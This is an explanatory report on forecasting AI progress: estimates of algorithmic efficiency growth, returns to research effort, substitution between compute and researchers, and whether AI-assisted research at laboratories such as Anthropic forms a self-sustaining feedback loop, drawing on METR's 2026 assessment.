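Laboratories could get round most of these obstacles with experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are the best way to improve on the existing evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning compute and staff to research teams at random. A laboratory with 40 teams could, for example, double the compute of 20 of them for three months and count the improvements each group finds in every month of the following year. Because the extra compute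 would be assigned at random, teams couldn't get it by being successful, and the two groups' inputs would no longer rise together. The months in which the groups' results diverged would show the lag from compute to better methods, which construction records and release dates don't capture.

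## How large are the returns to AI research inputs?

Steady growth makes the research lag in AI hard to measure, but it interferes less with estimating the returns to research effort, r. Estimating r requires only the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Both rates are uncertain, and published estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth range from about twofold to tenfold a year.

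### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of pretraining performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. They used results from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate implies a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and a 22,000-fold gain over the period.

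The method attributes to algorithms any improvement that growth in compute can't explain, but that split is unreliable because algorithms improved while compute grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this would cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten, leaving a yearly rate of about twofold.

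Pretraining performance also leaves out everything a laboratory does afterwards, such as reinforcement learning. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and a different group of co-authors used a capability score built from many benchmarks instead. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share algorithms and data and differ only in size. With an average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

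| Llama generation used to find k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly gain, best algorithms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |
| Average k | 0.168 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 9-fold (3 to 40) |

A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. Ho and his co-authors distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

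The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. A model can set a record in b by matching an older model's score with far less compute, so the ninefold rate is closer to the speed at which a follower can catch up with an existing model. Meta claimed a gain of this kind when it said it could match Llama 4 Maverick a year later with less than a tenth of the compute. These higher rates help estimate when a second company will reach a known level of capability, but they are too fast for estimating when that level will first be reached.

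Cunningham and colleagues list two more estimates that include work after pretraining: 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill and colleagues, and tenfold from a 2026 essay by Ho.

Much of the difference between threefold and sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency probably comes from reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models need much more compute each time someone uses them. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year for three years and also gets this tenfold boost once, the average gain is 6.5-fold a year. A forecaster who extrapolates the sixfold rate assumes another change of that size every few years.

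Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders have overestimated training compute, in which case the recent rates may also be too low. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the sixfold rate would be eightfold.

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a small modern transformer. They undid its improvements one at a time, such as the way it normalises its internal signals or encodes the position of words, and measured how much more compute the model needed each time to reach the same loss.

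Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the standard language networks before the transformer, the improvements cut the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, in data, tokenisers and mixture of experts, bring the total to about 76-fold. That total is far below 22,000-fold and equals 1.5-fold a year over 11 years.

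They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the gain from LSTMs to an early type of transformer was 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, added 3.7-fold at that scale. With the smaller improvements, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. These two changes, whose gains depend on size, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

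None of the experimental models had more than 29 million parameters, so a small error in the measured slope for LSTMs becomes a large one when extrapolated to 2023 scale. Researchers have also spent much less effort on tuning LSTMs at large sizes. Ho and colleagues let the effect of scale change over time in their 2024 model, and it made almost no difference. But historical data are a weak test of this, because the newer algorithms were nearly always in the larger models. The experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

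If Gundlach and colleagues are right, no single number describes algorithmic progress. They give the example of a mixture-of-experts transformer whose design stays the same while its training runs get larger each year. Its efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could do to a forecast:

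capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and doubling A leaves it at 100 because the laboratory lacks the compute to exploit better algorithms. A forecast that multiplies compute by efficiency would therefore be too optimistic about a period in which training runs stop growing.

They also offer another interpretation of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work better at a fixed size, as university groups already do to some extent.

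### What compute and researchers each contribute

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, measured the returns to compute and to scientists separately in computer vision. They collected 151 deep learning models from 2012 to 2021 tested on image classification or object detection. They defined each model's contribution as its improvement over the baseline models researchers used at the time.

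Compute was fairly easy to estimate from the papers. To measure the scientists, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records. The network had to squeeze everything it learned about a team into one number, which they used as the team's human capital. The model was:

rate of progress = constant × (human capital)^s × (compute)^c

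With both tasks combined, the elasticity of progress was 0.28 to 0.30 with respect to human capital (s) and 0.15 to 0.18 with respect to compute (c). Doubling a project's human capital is therefore associated with 21 to 23 per cent faster progress, doubling its compute with 11 to 13 per cent, and doubling both with 34 to 39 per cent.

In a competitive market, these exponents imply that a laboratory should spend 29 to 44 per cent of its research budget on compute, depending on the task and the version of the model. In American university science, equipment usually takes less than 20 per cent of the budget. Language models may need more compute than vision models, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of training a model.

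The exponents describe the returns to the size of a single project. Their sum, about 0.45, shouldn't be read as the λ of the whole field, because two separate teams may well achieve more than one team of twice the size. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared projects from the same year, which can't show how much harder ideas become to find over time. They took that figure from research on other fields, and it corresponds to a β of 0.5. Combining it with their own estimates gives an r of 0.85 to 0.95, which therefore rests partly on evidence from outside AI. Teams with promising ideas may also have got more compute, which would make compute look more productive than it is.

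### Returns in software

Estimating r directly requires a longer record of one technology. In the Jones law of motion, the growth rate of a technology itself changes at this speed:

growth of g_A = λ × g_I − β × g_A

g_A is the growth rate of the technology and g_I that of research effort. Dividing g_A by g_I gives r only when progress is steady, which makes the left-hand side zero. If progress is slowing, the division gives too high an r, and if progress is speeding up, it gives too low an r.

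Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs can produce a large error, because it treats the fast early progress of a young project as permanent. The efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish grew by 55 per cent a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the 255 measurements, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. On those figures, efficiency would eventually grow by only about 19 per cent a year if testing kept growing at the same rate. The fitted r is clearly above zero, but we can't tell from these data whether it is below one.

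For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one measure of progress, an average doubling time over several years or decades. They measured effort by counting how many people had published papers on each subject. A single number can't determine both λ and β, so they began with a very wide range of possible values and used the doubling time to narrow it. Before they added any data, the 90 per cent range for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5.

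| Software | Efficiency doubles every | r, median | r, 90 per cent range | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges don't account for possible errors in the model or the author counts. The data are thin, as with logic solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Their two-year doubling time comes from combining a finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling of hardware speed.

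Counting only authors also leaves out compute, which is a serious omission in computer vision. The table implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year. If compute makes up 35 per cent of research effort, as Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents suggest, effort in vision grew about 2.5-fold a year, and r falls from 1.45 to about 1.

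### An estimate for AI laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues made the same division for the companies that build large language models. They measured growth in research effort as the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. If laboratories spend sensibly, they move a dollar from staff to chips whenever that would gain them more, so the shares reflect how much each input matters.

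They took growth in algorithmic efficiency from the 2024 estimate, rounded to threefold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories had grown two- to threefold, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and they rounded both to threefold. Nobody knows the spending shares, but with equal growth rates the shares don't matter:

r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Each doubling of research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. This return, r, is one of three terms in a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself.

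The estimate is neat mainly because of the rounding. The table gives r for other growth rates that the evidence allows.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows | Effort grows 2-fold a year | Effort grows 3-fold a year | Effort grows 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold a year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold a year | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold a year | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

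The growth rates also cover different periods. The efficiency figure covers language models of all kinds from 2012 to 2023, while the staff and chip figures describe the industry over the past few years. Cunningham and colleagues left out the compute that AI systems use when doing research. That was reasonable for the period before 2024, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending on training data is also missing because the laboratories publish almost nothing about it.

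To predict when a capability will arrive, a forecaster also has to convert efficiency into capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They got this figure by comparing the scores and training compute of many models, so it probably includes some gains that came from better algorithms.

The Llama comparisons avoid this problem and suggest a smaller figure. The 2024 acceleration appears on both the index and the scale that Ho and his co-authors used, and matching the two makes one unit on their scale worth about 23 index points. Their average k is then about 2.7 index points per doubling. As a rough check, if training compute grew fourfold and efficiency 2.8-fold a year before April 2024, the index would have risen about 9 points a year at 2.7 points per doubling and about 16 at 4.5. It rose 8.3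 points a year.

With an r of 1 and 2.7 points per doubling, a laboratory that permanently doubled its research effort without enlarging its training runs would eventually be 2.7 points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its capabilities would then arrive about two months earlier at the frontier's pace since April 2024, or about four months earlier at the previous pace.

### Can compute replace researchers?

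Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of staff and compute, which assumes that a laboratory can partly replace one with the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so. When σ is zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. When σ is above one, either can largely replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes when a laboratory adds compute but no staff, assuming the two start out equally important.

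| σ | Research effort with 4 times the compute | Research effort with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2.6 | 2.3 | 35 |

The value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute, matters a great deal if one input grows much faster than the other, as we should expect if AI systems multiply the supply of research labour. It matters little while the two grow at similar rates, unless σ is close to zero.

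Whitfill and Wu got their conflicting estimates of σ for four laboratories, 2.6 and −0.1, from two different views of what research needs. The simpler version, which gave 2.6, was:

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

On this reading, the laboratories were replacing people with chips as compute got cheaper.

The other version assumes that a useful experiment must be about as large as the leading models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments a laboratory can afford. Those models grew so fast that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute got cheaper. A laboratory that bought more compute per researcher may only have been keeping the number of experiments per researcher from falling. On this reading, research needs compute and people in nearly fixed proportions.

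We can't tell from the data which result is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That ratio came from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, and Denain and Wu later estimated that research compute that year was about nine times training compute. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if it is the same every year, because the constant in the regression absorbs it, but a ratio that drifted over time would bias both results. The version with full-size experiments is especially weak because the assumption implies that every laboratory had enough compute to run the same number of them every year, so the input whose effect Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure never varied.

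The wage data are best for DeepMind and OpenAI, whose accounts cover 2014 to 2023 and 2016 to 2018 respectively. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40 per cent of total pay.

The results changed little when they reran the regressions with only DeepMind's data, without 2024, or with local wages to correct for reverse causation. In the simpler version, though, σ fell to 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.9 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. They describe these results as similar to the main ones, but a σ of 0.9 implies complements rather than substitutes. They also point out that if the simpler version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely.

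Besiroglu and colleagues found a σ very close to 1 in computer vision. Their data cover published projects rather than whole laboratories, but include a direct measure of compute. A σ of about 1 is a fair working assumption as long as staff and compute grow at roughly similar rates. Nobody has reliable evidence for a hundredfold change in either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to gather some, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

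### Are the returns higher than in the rest of the economy?

For the American economy, r is about 0.25 to 0.32, a quarter to a third of the estimate for AI laboratories.

| Field | What improves | r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Farm crops | Yield per acre | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Chess software | Compute needed for a given strength | 0.8 |
| AI laboratories | Training compute needed for a given result | About 1 (0.5 to 3.3) |
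| Computer vision | Compute needed for a given accuracy | 1.4, or about 1 counting compute as an input |
| Computer chips | Transistor density | About 5 |

AI laboratories should be much closer to their long-run growth rate than Stockfish was, so easy early gains in a young field are a weaker explanation for a high r. Fast-growing effort shortens the phase of early gains. At Stockfish's values, half the gap to the long-run rate closes in nearly eight years. With the same λ and effort that triples every year, it closes in about 19 months. Progress has also sped up since 2024, which would make the simple division understate r.

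In a young field, narrow input measures instead make r too low, as Intel's budget alone did for chips. The number of staff at a few leading laboratories has almost certainly grown faster than the worldwide community whose published work they use. An r of 1 may therefore be too low, although omitting growth in data spending and in AI systems' own research would make it too high.

The choice of output explains more of the gap. Algorithmic efficiency measures the compute saved in matching an earlier result. American productivity averages over the whole economy, including services that research hardly affects, and improves only when firms adopt new methods, so doubling it is not comparable to doubling algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can also estimate r only where progress is easy to measure, which favours software with a clear score. Chips have an r about five times that of the AI laboratories,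 so AI is not unusual among technologies with a precise technical measure. The economy-wide figure is therefore a poor reason to lower estimates of the returns in AI.

The better reason comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If most of the measured efficiency gain appears only because training runs keep getting larger, then dividing all of it by research effort credits researchers with gains that depended on growth in training compute. If we count only the 1.5-fold yearly gain that small models could use and assume that effort tripled every year, r is a little under 0.4, close to the figure for the American economy. That is probably too low for finished models, since it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining. An r of about 1 is reasonable for forecasts in which training runs keep growing at their recent rate. If they stop growing, a value between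 0.4 and 1 is safer, at least until researchers have had time to look for algorithms that don't need larger runs.

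## What happens to the forecast when AI does the research?

The calculation that put r, the returns to research effort, at about 1 for AI laboratories used staff and chips to measure effort. AI systems now do part of the research, so headcount no longer measures effort. A better model also speeds up the work on the next one, so a forecaster can't know next year's research effort without first forecasting next year's models.

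Suppose a laboratory triples its staff in a year, AI tools double the work each person does, and algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold. If effort is measured by headcount, r is 1.5. But effort grew sixfold once the tools are counted, so r is actually 0.9. A forecaster who used the higher figure would expect another tripling of staff to raise efficiency fivefold again, which would happen only if the tools doubled everyone's output a second time.

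### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues model AI-assisted research as a loop in which better algorithms make a more capable model, and the model helps researchers find better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while staff, compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if each improvement were sufficiently harder to find than the last.

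The condition is that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency must lead, after one trip round the loop, to a further gain of more than one per cent. Three elasticities multiplied together give the size of the further gain:

r × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

| Elasticity | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r | Long-run gain in efficiency from more research effort | About 1 |
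| Response of effort to capability | Rise in research effort when the models improve | Unknown |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Improvement in the models when algorithms become more efficient | About 6.5 |

Percentage changes in the Epoch Capabilities Index aren't meaningful, so Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index score. Under this definition, the 6.5 means that a one per cent increase in efficiency adds 0.065 index points, which is equivalent to their 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute.

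With 1 and 6.5 filled in, the product exceeds one if the unknown elasticity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The acceleration then sustains itself if one extra index point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

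Their rough estimate is that the speed-up actually grows by 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To meet the condition, the speed-up would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

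Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and for counting one missing response as a negative one. Research also speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments need compute. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55, so making researchers four times as fast raises research effort only about 2.1-fold, or 5 per cent a point.

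The 15 per cent threshold is no firmer. If a doubling of effective compute adds 2.7 index points, as the comparisons within Llama generations suggest, the threshold is about 26 per cent. But 9 per cent would be enough if r is above 1.7, and the evidence on AI laboratories allows values up to 3.3. The claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself therefore depends on r being near 1.

### Feedback below the threshold

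A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9 per cent a point, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6. If researchers make algorithms 10 per cent more efficient, the better models add 5.9 per cent to research effort, which eventually adds 5.9 per cent to efficiency. The next round adds 3.4 per cent, and so on, for a total efficiency gain of about 24 per cent.

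The same sum applies when staff and compute keep growing steadily, as they do in AI. Capability then grows 1 ÷ (1 − product) times as fast as it would without the loop. The table uses 1 for r and 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency.

| Gain in research productivity per index point | Product | Long-run speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 times |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 times |
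| 14% | 0.91 | 11 times |

Near the threshold, a small error in an elasticity that nobody has measured well greatly changes the forecast. Going from 5 to 9 per cent raises the speed-up from 1.5 to 2.4, while going from 12 to 14 raises it from 4.5 to 11.

The elasticities also change as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some kinds of research than others, which could cause a temporary growth spurt. If training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 per cent. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5 per cent, and the saving can never reach half. Some algorithms also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

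Another possibility is that only capabilities useful for improving algorithms accelerate. Someone forecasting the Epoch index might then see programming and mathematics improve faster, while skills that are harder to check improve at their old pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how fast the loop is running comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

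METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI, which has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the data used. It was about 1.7 before METR could add Anthropic's latest internal models, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The table shows how long Anthropic would take to gain 30 index points at each rate, starting from an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

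| Estimate | Speed-up | Time to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 24 months |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 21 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Before the latest internal models | 1.7 | 14 months |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 12 months |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 8 months |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

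METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can check the 1.9 figure much better than the 80 per cent.

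An error of this size matters for dating an arrival because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can date the doubling to within several months.

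### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if capability grows twice as fast, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

If training runs keep growing at their old rate, better algorithms must account for all of the extra growth in effective compute. If the two contributed equally to the earlier growth, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't speed up, labour must rise four- to ninefold, the square of that range. After months of faster progress the easiest improvements have gone, so Cotra puts the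 necessary speed-up at about tenfold.

This is close to the figure Anthropic's staff give informally, about twelvefold with the company's internal models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR has found such self-reports unreliable and Cotra thinks much higher or lower figures are plausible.

The self-reports don't show the loop getting stronger, either. If the speed-up rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold in the autumn while Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points, each point added about 8 per cent to the speed-up. That is slightly below the earlier 9 per cent and about half the threshold.

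### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Cotra's calculation holds the growth of experiment compute fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase that growth. If AI lets researchers test ten ideas in the time one used to take, the company needs ten times the compute to run the tests.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model:

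software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the extra progress on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 per cent. Splitting METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute.

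*Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, explains that the argument's weak point is its assumption that compute costs the same however much a company wants. In practice, a laboratory has to buy scarce chips or take them from customers and training runs. If each doubling raised the price of more compute about 2.5-fold, Anthropic would buy much less of it and AI's share would return to 80 per cent. Anthropic did pay a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026.

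Anthropic's accounts are inconclusive. Its compute spending grew nearly sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, and will grow about 4.2-fold in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third. That is faster than in 2025 but slower than in 2024, and the totals include compute for customers as well as research.

Tadepalli and METR are also partly answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the speedup nor the compute, and METR's attribution to AI is reasonable. The split between labour and compute matters more for the future, because better AI can keep raising labour, while research compute has to come from data centres that take years to build. If 45 per cent of the gain depends on compute, the acceleration will fade once Anthropic can't expand its research compute any faster.

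### A late arrival of the earlier speed-up

After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread running since that year. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the frontier accelerated because OpenAI's models did, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025 in much the same way, with the slope suddenly doubling and the trend straight before and after. If reasoning models had sped up the frontier once and AI systems doing research had sped it up again, it should now be moving at four times its original rate. Instead, each laboratory has sped up once, by about twofold.

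METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration would raise the baseline rate. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure refers to the current acceleration, so the two positions differ mainly on what has kept progress fast since then.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, which counts against the simple version of nostalgebraist's argument. For the argument to hold, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning, rather than the method itself, would have to have arrived late. That is possible, but Anthropic hasn't published the compute figures that would confirm it.

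OpenAI offers the best test. Its researchers also rely heavily on AI, so if AI help can double the rate of progress, OpenAI's models should show another break. No such break had appeared when nostalgebraist commented, and its absence favours the catch-up explanation. But OpenAI's use of AI in research took off only in the first half of 2026, so its effect on finished models may not have had time to appear.

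dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, combined the two accounts by redrawing METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this matched the data quite well. The data don't strongly favour any one account, so a forecaster should allow for both a one-off gain and a smaller, continuing speed-up from AI.

### What AI can do in research

Direct tests of research ability avoid some of the problems of inferring it from the pace of progress. AI models do very well on tasks with a clear score. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

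Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of its human researchers on AI research choices that need judgement. Claude models released in 2025 did better about half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. The improvement is clear but much smaller than in the coding test. Cunningham and colleagues also report that recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems.

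The amount of code is a poorer measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding has a weight of one half in a researcher's output, eight times as much code raises output 2.8-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

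Progress on real work inside companies looks slower than progress on benchmarks. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon implied. These tasks are probably closer to what research requires than benchmark tasks are, so benchmarks may overstate how fast the loop is strengthening.

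### AI work as an input

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at no more than 1 per cent, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. If OpenAI's total research compute was growing threefold a year, the compute used by these coding systems grew about 170-fold in those six months.

An input growing that fast matters even with a small weight. If AI coding has a weight of 5 per cent in research effort and everything else triples each year, effort grows 2.2-fold in the six months, compared with 1.7-fold without AI coding. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the right weight.

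Compute alone also understates the research input, because a better model does more research with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting effective AI researchers as the compute used to run them multiplied by a quality factor. Older evidence implies that one more index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Each index point then raises research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers.

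| Share of research spending on AI researchers | Gain in effort per index point |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 to 3% |
| 50% | 7.5 to 15% |
| 100% | 15 to 30% |

By this method, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold. In one week of July 2026, AI-led research used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute. From that share, the method would give 2 to 4 per cent a point, well below the 9 per cent from staff surveys. The method assumes that a laboratory already spends the right amount on each input, but the AI-led share grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that laboratories were still far from that. So the method probably underestimates the figure, whereas the surveys overestimate it.

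A forecaster would now need several series that headcount and chip counts can't replace.

| Series | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to run AI on research | Measures the quantity of AI labour | OpenAI's 100-fold growth, one week at Anthropic |
| Score and date of the best internal model | Laboratories use models they haven't released | A few of Anthropic's AECI scores |
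| Experiment compute, apart from final training runs | Limits how many of the AI's ideas a laboratory can test | Outside estimates for a few companies |
| Research speed with and without the newest model | Converts capability into research effort | Staff surveys and code counts |

Regular updates to the figures Anthropic published in September would help with the rows on AI research compute and experiment compute, but not with the scores of internal models or research speed. Cunningham and colleagues think a randomised trial of the benefit from a more capable model would be the ideal way to measure research speed.

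Even the inputs that companies buy now depend partly on the models, through the revenue the models bring in. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration reflects Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and makes up more of the total each year. The total can therefore accelerate even if no single company's growth does. Whether or not individual companies are accelerating, a budget forecast also contains a forecast of capability, because revenue depends partly on what the models can do.

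### Does the lag shorten?

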